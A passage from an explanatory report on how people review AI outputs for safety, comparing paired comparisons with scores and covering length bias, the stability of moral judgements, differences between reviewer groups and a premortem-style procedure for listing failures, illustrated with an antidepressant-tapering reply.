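In 99.3% of the pairs, the output the model wrote for the higher quality level was the longer one, and excellent outputs were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Length could therefore have swayed the lawyers, though they can't have picked the longer output every time, or they would have matched the intended order almost perfectly.

Yang and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent output unchanged and had the model rewrite the weaker one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent output by as much as it had been shorter. The excellent output's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

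A simple model splits the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q:

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. Length is associated with 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%, with a wide confidence interval of about 44% to 94%. The estimate is valid only if the rewriting changed nothing except length, which is doubtful. A longer memo may contain more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer it.

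Based on the model, the excellent output would have won 57.0% of the time if the outputs had been equally long. That is close to the 54.2% that the lawyers achieved with criteria. The two figures do not cover quite the same pairs, and nobody scored the lengthened outputs, so length may have helped the scores as well. Still, the advantage of comparisons in this experiment could come mostly from people noticing which document was longer.

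This is a serious problem for safety reviews. A reviewer who takes length as a sign of care may choose a six-paragraph reply about stopping an antidepressant, with a dangerous tapering schedule in the fourth paragraph, over a short reply that sends the user to the prescriber. High agreement among reviewers would not reveal the mistake, as with the five who all chose the neat table. A system that learns from such choices will write longer replies, which make dangerous sentences harder to find.

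Researchers can check whether length sways reviewers by including some pairs in which the shorter output is known to be safer and measuring how often reviewers choose it. This is better than removing all length differences, because warnings take up space.

### Correcting for each reviewer's habits

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found scores more reliable than comparisons for judging translations. They had 16 university students score 800 machine translations from German to English on a five-point scale, and 14 students compare the same translations in 400 pairs. The highest agreement they report, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons. A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence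 Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), cites these figures as evidence that the common belief that comparisons are more reliable is false for translation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the two formats were equally reliable before any corrections. A difference appeared only as the researchers adjusted and filtered the data.

| Treatment of the data | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
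| None | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Scores corrected for each student's habits | 0.28 | no equivalent |
| Least self-consistent students also removed | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Most disputed translations removed instead | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The correction for scoring habits is the most useful part, since some people rarely give less than a 4 and others rarely give more than a 3. Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted each student's average from that student's scores and divided by their spread, so a 4 from a harsh marker counts for more than a 4 from a lenient one. They had no such correction for comparisons, where a student who sees two equally bad translations has to pick one for reasons of their own or answer "no preference".

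After this correction, a score shows only whether an output is better or worse than the reviewer's average, not whether it is acceptable. The correction can also make unsafe outputs look safer. If one reviewer happens to receive the worst batch, their low average looks like harshness, and the correction raises all their scores. Developers should use it only when every reviewer has judged a similar mix of outputs, and should keep the original scores for release decisions.

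Removing inconsistent students had a much larger effect. All the students had judged some translations twice, and the researchers dropped students whose two sets of answers matched poorly. They used a different cut-off for each format, which left 8 of the 16 scorers and 5 of the 14 comparers. These groups can't show which format is more reliable, because they are so small and were picked by different rules. This kind of filter also keeps any reviewer who always prefers the longer output, since that reviewer's answers are consistent.

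The students, however, agreed with their own earlier answers more when comparing than when scoring, with an average alpha of 0.51 for comparisons and 0.40 for scores. With so few students, that difference could be due to chance.

Kreutzer and colleagues chose pairs of translations that differed in quality but were close in length, so their students could not use length as a cue. Comparisons had no real advantage over scores in how well reviewers agreed with each other. In JudgmentBench, where length was a nearly perfect cue, comparisons were much better than scores at recovering the intended order. Length is a plausible explanation for the contrast, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

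Scores were also better for training. A translation system that learned from a model of the students' scores improved by 1.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 0.8 points for one that learned from a model of their comparisons.

### Do both formats pick the same winner?

In an early study of AI replies, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that scores and paired comparisons often gave different verdicts. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual replies, and separate comparisons of the same replies in 500 pairs. They checked whether the reply with the higher score had also won the comparison. For human reviewers, the two verdicts differed in 59.4% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives 58%, but in the results table that is the figure for the AI judge, GPT-3.5.

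This sounds as though people contradict themselves more often than not. The full table, in percentages of all pairs, is less alarming.

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: reply 1 | Comparison: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: tie** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Scores: reply 1 higher** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **Scores: reply 2 higher** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Most of these are hardly contradictions. Around 80% of the scores were above 4, so many pairs of replies got equal scores, and a reviewer who thinks both replies deserve a 6 may still prefer one of them. Reversals, in which the higher-scoring reply lost the comparison, were still common. They made up 14.2% of all pairs and about a third of the pairs where both formats produced a winner.

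The study also used different people for the two formats, 13 for each, so ordinary disagreement between people adds to the inconsistency between formats. To measure agreement among the people making comparisons, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's choice against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Applying the same half-credit rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between the formats. Combined answers from several people should agree better than one person's answer does, so the format probably made some difference, but much of the inconsistency may be the normal disagreement of people judging similar replies.

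The preferred and rejected replies both averaged 49.5 words, so length had no visible effect here. These were short replies to everyday requests, and a 50-word reply is easier to read in full than a legal memo.

The choice of format affected whether one version of an AI system looked clearly better than another. The researchers used GPT-3.5's judgements to build two improved versions of the system, one from comparisons and one from scores. They then had people judge each version against a fixed rival. When people compared replies, the version built from comparisons raised the system's win rate by 11.2 points, while the version built from scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored replies, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

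Seeing two replies at once may affect reviewers' judgments as much as the question they are asked. Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for replies shown side by side, and these put the replies in a different order from separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. Safety reviews sometimes collect scores side by side too. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers saw two replies together, scored each one's safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and also ranked the replies for helpfulness. A borderline reply may look safer beside a terrible one than it would alone, so these scores may not carry over to replies that users see alone.

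### The same experts in both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts do both tasks, to avoid comparing results from different people. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and colour. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5, then compared the paintings in pairs after a two-day break.

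The experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795, on a scale from 0 to 1) than on scores (0.697). This gap overstates the advantage of comparisons, because each painting's place in an expert's ranking came from about 24 comparisons but only one score. A fairer test converts the scores into choices on the same pairs. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was then 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores. The advantage of comparisons tended to be larger for vaguer qualities, such as overall merit and artistic conception, than for colour.

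The fixed task order may have helped the comparisons, since the experts already knew the paintings when they started comparing. However, the experts could consult reference paintings while scoring, and reviewers of AI outputs often lack similar references.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the scores about 7. A typical expert took only 21 to 28 seconds per comparison, but each genre had 612 pairs to compare and only 50 paintings to score. Claims that comparisons are quicker usually refer to a single judgement, and the whole job can be far slower. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether another 100 hours of scoring would have closed the gap in agreement. They also needed the scores to place their rankings on the 1-to-5 scale, using as anchors paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on.

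### The same comparison three days later

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one reply drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their first answers. They chose the same reply in 51 (68%).

If every participant has a usual choice for each pair and makes it 80% of the time, a participant who judges the same pair twice will give matching answers in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. At this level of stability, a single comparison is a fairly weak sign of what the person thinks.

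Retest stability was 73.9% for replies that participants had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better". It makes sense that stronger preferences were more stable, but with 46 and 29 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. The painting experts were more consistent, giving the same answer in 78% to 93% of repeated comparisons, but they saw the repeated pairs within the same phase of the study and were judging something they knew well.

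The participants in the memory study gave no separate scores, so the 68% is not evidence that scoring would have been more or less stable. They were also stating personal preferences, which can reasonably change from day to day, whereas a reviewer's view of whether a taper is too fast should stay the same.

### Choosing a format for a safety review

None of these experiments compared the reliability of the two formats on a question about safety alone. The people in them judged circles, gestures, legal work, translations, paintings and the usefulness of personal details. Bansal and colleagues listed harmlessness with accuracy and coherence as things to consider, but did not report it separately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* measured safety, but only with scores. Elhassan and colleagues had clinicians score harmlessness directly, but asked for the better answer in the comparisons.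 The study in which parents judged AI replies for risks to children came closest to a direct test, and the parents' chance-corrected agreement was about the same in both formats.

The choice must therefore depend on how well the conditions in these other fields match those of the review. Comparisons are probably the better choice when the team only needs to know which of two systems is safer, the outputs differ noticeably, and the relevant kind of safety is hard to define in written criteria. They also suit a large pool of reviewers who each judge only a few outputs, because a reviewer's scoring habits can't be worked out from so few scores. The case for comparisons is much weaker when one system writes longer outputs than the other.

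Scores make more sense than paired comparisons when each reviewer judges many outputs, when there are too many outputs to compare in pairs, or when most outputs are similarly good or bad. For example, if one reply suggests tapering an antidepressant over ten days and another suggests two weeks, reviewers asked to pick the safer one would choose almost at random, while a reviewer scoring them separately could mark both as unsafe.

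A team with time for a pilot can test both formats by taking a few dozen outputs whose safety has already been settled by specialists, having one group of reviewers score them and another compare them in pairs, and counting each group's errors per hour of work. The set should include pairs in which the safer output is shorter. Both groups should judge some of the outputs again a few days later to measure retest stability.

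## How stable moral judgements are and how far reviewers differ

A pharmacist can say whether two weeks is too short a taper, but some safety questions have no expert answer. Suppose the user has decided to stop the antidepressant tomorrow, whatever anyone advises, and asks how to get through the first week. One reply gives practical help, while the other declines and urges the user to ring the prescriber. Which is safer depends partly on how far a reviewer thinks an AI system should go along with a risky decision. Two reviewers may disagree about that, and the same reviewer may answer differently a week later.

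### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers to a moral question. Participants chose which of two fictional patients, shown side by side, should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. To make the repeats harder to spot, the researchers swapped the patients' sides at random and changed the order of their details. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but the results are based only on the 19 and 52, respectively, who answered at least half of the 600 questions.

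Stability here means how often a participant shown the same question repeatedly gave their more common answer. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average over twenty repetitions, because one side usually comes up more often.

In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy, and participants gave their usual answer 99.0% to 99.6% of the time. On the three hard pairs, they did so 85.8% to 87.9% of the time. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second only 10, but the second had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Boerstler and colleagues report that participants changed their answers on controversial pairs roughly 10–18% of the time across the two studies, but in their tables the rate is 10–14% for the pairs that met their definition of controversial. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time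 on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the hard pairs participants took longer over their unusual answers (11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average) than over their usual ones (9.1 to 10.0). The number of differences between the patients doesn't seem to explain them either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, just like the hard ones.

The best explanation is that people waver when two patients seem about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to score each patient's priority. On the hard pairs, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). Part of this correlation comes from the method itself, because about a fifth of the answers used to estimate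 the weights came from the repeated pairs.

#### What this means for a survey given once

At 86% stability, a single answer to a hard question has a 14% chance of differing from the participant's usual one. The published averages and spreads imply that a participant who answers the same hard question twice gives matching answers about 80% of the time. The 68% for people who repeated comparisons of AI replies after three days is best compared with this 80%, not with the 86%.

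In a large survey, random changes in people's answers partly cancel out, but they also pull the result towards an even split. If 68% of people usually favour one patient and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, the survey will show about 63%, a smaller majority for the same patient. With only 52 participants, chance differences in who took part are a bigger worry.

Inconsistent answers matter more when a decision rests on one or two reviewers. Asking a reviewer three times on different days and taking the more common answer raises the chance of getting their usual view from 86% to about 95%, if each answer is independent. Repetition doesn't help when a reviewer is evenly split, and some participants scored only 50% on a hard pair.

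The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and each patient was described in a list of four or five facts. Reviewers of AI outputs first have to find the relevant facts in the text, so their judgements could easily be less stable.

### Judged alone or side by side

A reviewer's answer also depends on whether they see a second output. Psychologists call judging two options together joint evaluation, and judging one alone separate evaluation. People can prefer one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation.

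In one experiment in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), students said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the undamaged dictionary tended to offer more. Hsee argues that anyone can see a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have another dictionary to compare it with.

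If that is right, telling people what counts as a good value should remove the reversal. A later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describes a test with two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), and the other held more discs (20 against 5). All participants knew that less distortion was better, but only some knew the range of distortion on the market. The table shows the average price participants were willing to pay.

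| What participants knew | Together: better sound | Together: more discs | Alone: better sound | Alone: more discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that less distortion is better | $228 | $204 | $212 | $256 |
| Also that most players range from 0.002% to 0.012% | $222 | $186 | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the preference reversed. With it, people favoured the better sound in both formats.

The length of a taper, like the distortion figure, is hard to judge on its own. A reviewer who knows little about antidepressants may not know whether two weeks is fast, but can easily tell that a reply is polite and well organised. A reply that recommends a two-week taper could therefore score well alone. Beside a three-month plan it looks rushed, but only to a reviewer who knows that slower is generally safer.

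Giving reviewers the missing fact may work as well as giving them a second output. Hsee and colleagues also asked 294 students to rate an applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. Without information about the exam, they rated a score of 1,100 at 5.1 on average and a score of 1,400 at 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. Other students knew only that the average score was 1,250, and their ratings rose sharply between scores of 1,200 and 1,300 but hardly changed elsewhere.

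Safety reviewers need to know the shortest acceptable taper, not just the range in the batch. If every reply recommends between one day and three weeks, a reviewer who knows only that range may treat ten days as reasonable even if it is too short.

According to Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, people tend to average pieces of information when they judge one option alone and add them up when they compare two. When a CV is judged alone, adding a mildly good job to an excellent one can therefore lower its rating. Hsee (1998) found a similar effect with dinnerware. When people judged each set alone, they valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. Neither experiment tested safety judgements, but reviewers who score replies one at a time might similarly give a lower score to a reply with one vital warning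 and four trivial ones than to a reply with only the vital warning.

### Moral judgements reverse too

An early example of the reversal comes from a 1992 experiment on fairness by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, described by Hsee and colleagues. Participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When the settlements were shown side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they were shown one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

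Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, found that people's judgement of which act was worse reversed when they read about both acts instead of only one. In one version, a drug company raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In another, it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version rated the company's conduct from 1 to 10, where 10 was very unethical. They rated the direct price rise 6.85 and the sale 5.05, even though patients paid more after the sale. People who read both versions judged the sale to be worse, by an average of 0.94 on a scale from −5 to 5. The same reversal occurred with a developer who either half-cleaned a toxic site or sold it to someone who didn't clean it at all.

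This could matter for reviews of AI agents, which can hand a harmful step to another program or a contractor. A reviewer who scores one record at a time may be too lenient towards an agent that delegated the harmful step. But the leniency isn't always a mistake. In a further experiment, Paharia and colleagues found that people who judged more reflectively still judged indirect harm less harshly, but only where the indirectness suggested that the company knew less about the outcome or had less control over it.

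#### Two trolley problems at once

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017) compares the choices of people who saw one moral dilemma with those of people who saw two together. In both dilemmas, a runaway railway car is about to kill several workers. In the "divert" case, flipping a switch sends the car onto a side track, which kills one worker and saves three. In the "drop" case, flipping a switch drops a large man in front of the car, which kills him and saves five. When people saw only one case, 75.5% would divert the car in the first and 41% would drop the man in the second. Another group saw both cases at once and had time to flip only one switch. In that group, 18.1% chose to divert the car, 45% chose to drop the man and 37.2% chose to do nothing.

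Much of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% would occur even if nobody changed their mind. Someone who accepts both acts when asked about them separately should choose to drop when they can throw only one switch, because that saves more people. If everyone willing to drop is also willing to divert, the answers to the separate cases predict how the third group would have chosen without any change of mind.

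| Choice when both cases appear together | Predicted with no change of mind | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one man, save five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert, killing one and saving three | 34.5% | 18.1% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37.2% |

On this reckoning, the comparison moved about 16% of people away from diverting, and most of them chose to do nothing.

Barak-Corren and colleagues think people who face both cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" supports dropping, and "never cause harm" supports doing nothing. Diverting without dropping requires a subtler principle, that harm can be acceptable as a side effect where it would not be as a means. Few people can state this principle unprompted.

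Another of their experiments asked for moral ratings, so the limit of one switch did not affect the answers. Diverting scored 6.0 out of 10 and dropping scored 5.0 when each was judged alone. When the two were judged together, dropping was rated higher by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.87. The reversal is probably real but small.

### Does comparison improve moral judgement?

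*Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality* (2011) recommends comparing options to limit the influence of emotion. *The power of the cognition-emotion distinction for morality*, a later reply to a critic by the researchers behind the idea, accepts that people use both emotion and reasoning in either format, and claims only that emotion has more influence when people judge one option at a time. The drug company case supports this claim, since few people would defend giving a firm credit for arranging a larger price rise through somebody else. Comparing the two versions made the patients' costs hard to ignore.

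The trolley experiments are less reassuring, because comparison made people's choices more consistent with simple principles, which aren't necessarily right. Philosophers have for decades defended the distinction between causing harm as a side effect and causing it as a means. A reviewer who sees a real moral difference between two replies but can't explain it may ignore it and apply a cruder rule.

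Comparisons also depend on which options are present. Barak-Corren and colleagues cite work by Shallow and others in which participants rated three responses to a runaway trolley. A response got a lower rating when one of the alternatives led to a similar number of deaths. This effect would be a problem in safety reviews, where the verdict on one reply shouldn't depend on the other replies in the batch.

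A forced choice can hide people who reject both options. When Barak-Corren and colleagues repeated the trolley experiment, about a third of participants chose to do nothing. Asked for a second choice, most of them picked dropping, which brought its share of the whole group to 65%. A developer who saw only that figure would not know how many participants had wanted neither act.

Comparison is most useful when people reverse a judgement because they were missing a fact, as with the CD players. When they reverse it because principles conflict, there is no special reason to trust one format over the other. A cautious team could have reviewers score each output alone, with the relevant limits in front of them, then show them the outputs as a pair and ask anyone who reverses their verdict to say why.

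### Error or disagreement?

If reviewers split evenly on an output, they may all be guessing, or half may firmly disagree with the other half. Asking each reviewer to judge the same output more than once can show which is happening. The table gives estimates for four of the repeated kidney pairs, calculated from the published averages, spreads and splits.

| Pair (how the choices split) | Same participant, two showings agree | Two different participants agree |
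|---|---|---|
| Easy (99 to 1) | 98% | 98% |
| Hard (72 to 28) | 82% | 60% |
| Hard (63 to 37) | 79% | 53% |
| Hard (53 to 47) | 80% | 50% |

On the most evenly split pair, two participants agreed no more often than chance, but each participant gave the same answer 80% of the time when asked again. Participants disagreed mostly because they had different priorities.

Boerstler and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from statistical models trained to predict each participant's choices. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. But each same-person model was trained on a single session, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of a person's sessions. Even for an imaginary participant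 who followed fixed rules perfectly, single-session models agreed only 88.6% of the time, so the true gap is probably larger than six percentage points.

Reviewers can disagree consistently because one of them is mistaken about a fact. For example, one reviewer may consistently approve of halving the tablet because they don't know about slow-release tablets. The remedy is to tell both reviewers the fact and ask again. If they now agree, the disagreement came from the mistake. If one still thinks that the AI system should help an adult who has understood the risk, they differ about values, and more training in pharmacology won't change that.

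### Who rates an output as harmful

*Just a Strange Pic*, a 2025 Google study by Wang, Díaz and colleagues, looked at how safety ratings vary between groups. The researchers recruited 637 people with a planned mix of gender, age and ethnicity to review 1,000 AI-made images, along with the prompts that produced them. The prompts were adversarial, meaning that people had written them to draw out harmful images. Reviewers rated, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

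| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, so "Is this harmful?" is ambiguous unless the form says to whom. The groups differed more in their ratings of harm to themselves than of harm to others. White reviewers, for instance, rated harm to themselves 0.39 points lower than Black reviewers did, and harm to others 0.19 points lower.

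The group differences barely changed when Wang and colleagues removed the sexual and gender-related images from the comparison between women and men, and the images about race and nationality from the comparison between white and non-white reviewers. The differences therefore probably don't arise mainly because women and non-white reviewers saw more images that demeaned people like them. The cause remains unclear, and the differences are modest on a five-point scale, but a developer who recruits mostly white men can expect lower harm ratings.

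#### What a majority vote removes

Suppose one reviewer in five recognises a harm that the others miss, because of their job or background. If a developer picks five reviewers at random and goes by the majority, the panel will flag the output only about 6% of the time. Most panels will include at least one person who noticed the problem, but they will usually be outvoted. Adding reviewers makes this worse, since a larger panel is even less likely to have a majority who recognise the harm.

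A single ranking can hide a minority view in the same way. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) discusses an earlier system that pooled 289 people's choices into one Bradley-Terry score for each type of patient. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1.000, and one who drank heavily scored 0.103. Under the model, people would choose the heavy drinker in about 9% of comparisons between the two, but an algorithm that follows the ranking would never do so.

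Instead of using a single ranking, Freedman estimates the whole spread of views and draws a new set of priorities from it whenever a patient and donor join the scheme. In simulations, the resulting matches ranked higher in the drawn priorities than matches made under the single ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because the algorithm used those same priorities to choose the matches. Choosing between moral views at random also makes more sense for a scarce kidney, where someone must go without, than for an AI reply. If a tenth of reviewers warn that a reply could kill someone, the developer can investigate and rewrite it.

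For safety reviews, it is better to keep the share of reviewers who flagged each output, broken down by group where the groups are large enough, and to read the minority's reasons before deciding whether those reviewers are mistaken.

### Reasons that the categories left out

The Google reviewers marked whether each image was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and could explain their judgements in an optional comment box. Wang and colleagues analysed the 5,372 comments and found many reasons that these categories did not cover.

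Emotion was the most visible one. Reviewers mentioned fear 233 times and sadness 62 times in their comments, and some warned that an image could bring back a trauma, such as sexual harassment at work. Nearly half of the mentions of fear were about violent images, but the next largest share were about images that reviewers had not marked as harmful. Another 168 comments expressed confusion about what the image or prompt meant.

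Reviewers also judged the prompt, although they had been told to prioritise the image. Some wrote that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture. A single harm rating mixes what the user was trying to do with what the system did in response, which are separate problems for a developer.

Reviewers also judged distorted faces and bodies inconsistently. Developers usually treat these distortions as quality faults, but one reviewer took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a different one as harmless. Reviewers also seemed to prioritise nudity over other harms, so a stereotype in the same image could go unrecorded. Wang and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for a primary and a secondary harm, which would be an easy fix.

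The comments are better understood as a list of things to check than as a set of new safety categories, since some of these reasons, such as an image being odd or sad, don't imply harm to anyone. The list is also uneven, because reviewers commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated. A third of the reviewers never commented, and 14% left more than 20 comments each.

A distorted face can make an image seem more harmful than it is, and an apology can make a text seem safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 AI judges pairs of replies that were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a margin of 97 percentage points, and most of the other judges tended to prefer it too. The effect was much weaker when the two replies came from different AI systems. In that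 case, adding apologies to one system's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Padding a reply with extra words made little difference, and the judges that reacted to it mostly preferred the unpadded version.

People labelled only the unaltered replies in that experiment, so it can't show whether apologies mislead them too. A developer could test this by adding the same opening to a few unsafe replies and counting how often reviewers judge the apologetic version safer than the original.

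## Asking reviewers to anticipate failures

The people who rated AI-made images for Google could choose whether to write a comment, but in failure listing the comment is the whole task. Reviewers have to imagine events that haven't happened, and both the procedure and the wording of the question can change what they list.

Much of the practical experience comes from project management, where teams use an exercise called a premortem. The team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a short version in which people write down reasons alone for a few minutes and then read them out in turn. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes a fuller version in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, which draws on almost eight years of use at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina.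 The procedure below adapts both versions to AI outputs.

### The procedure, step by step

The example is again the reply that tells a user to halve the dose of an antidepressant for two weeks and then stop.

#### 1. Describe the output and its use

Reviewers need the full reply, the user's question and a short note on the setting. Here the note might explain that adults use the system on their phones, it has no access to medical records, and nobody checks on the user afterwards. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, treats defining a specific user and their tasks as part of the groundwork for an AI system. EFCOG's briefings cover a project's first period of operation as well as its construction, because some weaknesses only matter in use. The equivalent period for a reply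 is the weeks after the user reads it.

EFCOG invites a specialist from each area of the project, plus a "wild card" with broad experience but no direct connection to it. A panel for this reply could include a pharmacist, a family doctor and someone who has come off an antidepressant, with a bus depot manager as the wild card.

#### 2. Have each reviewer write alone

In EFCOG's teams, people write in silence for up to 20 minutes, and the organiser moves on when fewer than a fifth of them are still writing. The silence stops the most talkative people from steering everyone else. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a meta-analysis which found that brainstorming groups produce fewer unique ideas than people working alone. Their own experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between group and individual premortems in confidence in a plan or understanding of it,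 but it did not measure the number of ideas.

The form shouldn't demand a fixed number of failures. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure, before a real exam or just after they learned their grades. Both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind affected the students' judgements. A reviewer who has to find 12 failures and gets stuck after five might take the difficulty as a sign that the reply is safe. An empty list is also poor evidence of safety, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns against assuming that a system is safe because a brief brainstorm produced no hazards.

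#### 3. Ask who is harmed, and by what chain of events

People asked about harm in general tend to answer in general terms. In 2020 NeurIPS, a large AI conference, required researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read the statements in 35 of the accepted papers. In one, the researchers wrote that a failure of their method would "confuse researchers or engineers" but have no ethical or social consequences. In a more useful statement, the researchers named a group at risk, people paid to label data on crowdsourcing sites.

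Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend working out who could be affected, what they could lose and how it would happen. The people affected may never have used the system.

| | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Users | A bus driver whose antidepressant leaves the body quickly, and the passengers |
| Fault in the reply | Bad medical advice | No mention of dizziness, a common withdrawal symptom |
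| Chain of events | Could be dangerous | The driver halves the dose on Monday, feels dizzy on Thursday, blames a cold and goes to work |
| Harm | Health problems | A crash |

The vague entry is true, but the developer can't tell from it which part of the reply to change, and nobody could estimate how likely the harm is. A quick check is to show an entry to a colleague who hasn't met the panel and ask them to point to the fault in the reply.

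#### 4. Pool the lists and merge duplicates

In Klein's version, people take turns reading out one reason that no one has given yet, until the lists run out. This gives quieter people a chance to speak, but it hides how many people thought of the same failure. The organiser should therefore copy the written lists before anyone reads aloud, because the number of people who listed each failure helps estimate how many failures the whole panel missed.

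Suppose a second reviewer wrote that an older user gets dizzy and falls downstairs. The fault and the remedy are the same as in the bus driver's case, so the organiser can merge the two entries and list both harms. Suppose a third reviewer wrote that a user mistakes withdrawal for the return of depression and restarts the drug. That entry should stay separate, because a warning about dizziness would not prevent that mistake.

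#### 5. Grade severity and likelihood

EFCOG's teams eventually grade each risk as high, moderate or low. For a quicker ranking, each person gets about three sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most. This vote mixes severity with likelihood, and a rare but lethal failure could get no notes.

Grading severity and likelihood separately is safer. The chain of events helps with likelihood because reviewers can estimate one link at a time. Suppose 10,000 users receive the reply, 5,000 follow it, 1,500 of those become dizzy, 30 of the dizzy users drive for a living, and 10 of those drivers go to work anyway. These numbers are invented, but a pharmacist could check the share who become dizzy against clinical trials, and the developer could survey users to find out how many follow such advice.

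| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dizzy user drives or falls | Death or serious injury | Low | Name the common withdrawal symptoms and advise against driving while dizzy |
| A user mistakes withdrawal for relapse and restarts the drug | Years of unnecessary treatment | Moderate | Explain how the timing of the two differs |
| Depression returns, and a user who expected no trouble tells nobody | Death | Low | List the warning signs and whom to call |

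Some teams multiply the severity and likelihood grades into one number, which can hide the worst failures. On scales from 1 to 5, a very unlikely death (5 × 1) scores the same as near-certain mild nausea (1 × 5).

#### What the exercise costs

A premortem at Savannah River took about three hours, including time to plan a response to each risk. In 39 premortems, teams listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem. EFCOG concludes that the technique finds risks "far more efficiently" than other techniques, but gives no figures for them. In the 19 projects that had graded their risks, 81% of the risks from premortems were moderate or low, so a long list can contain few serious risks.

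Reviewing one short reply should take much less than three hours, but no developer could do it for every reply. It makes more sense to review a few representative replies to a common and risky type of request, then use the resulting list of failures to write tests or scoring criteria for the rest.

### Four ways to word the question

The procedure works with several different questions. For the antidepressant reply, they might look like this:

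| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
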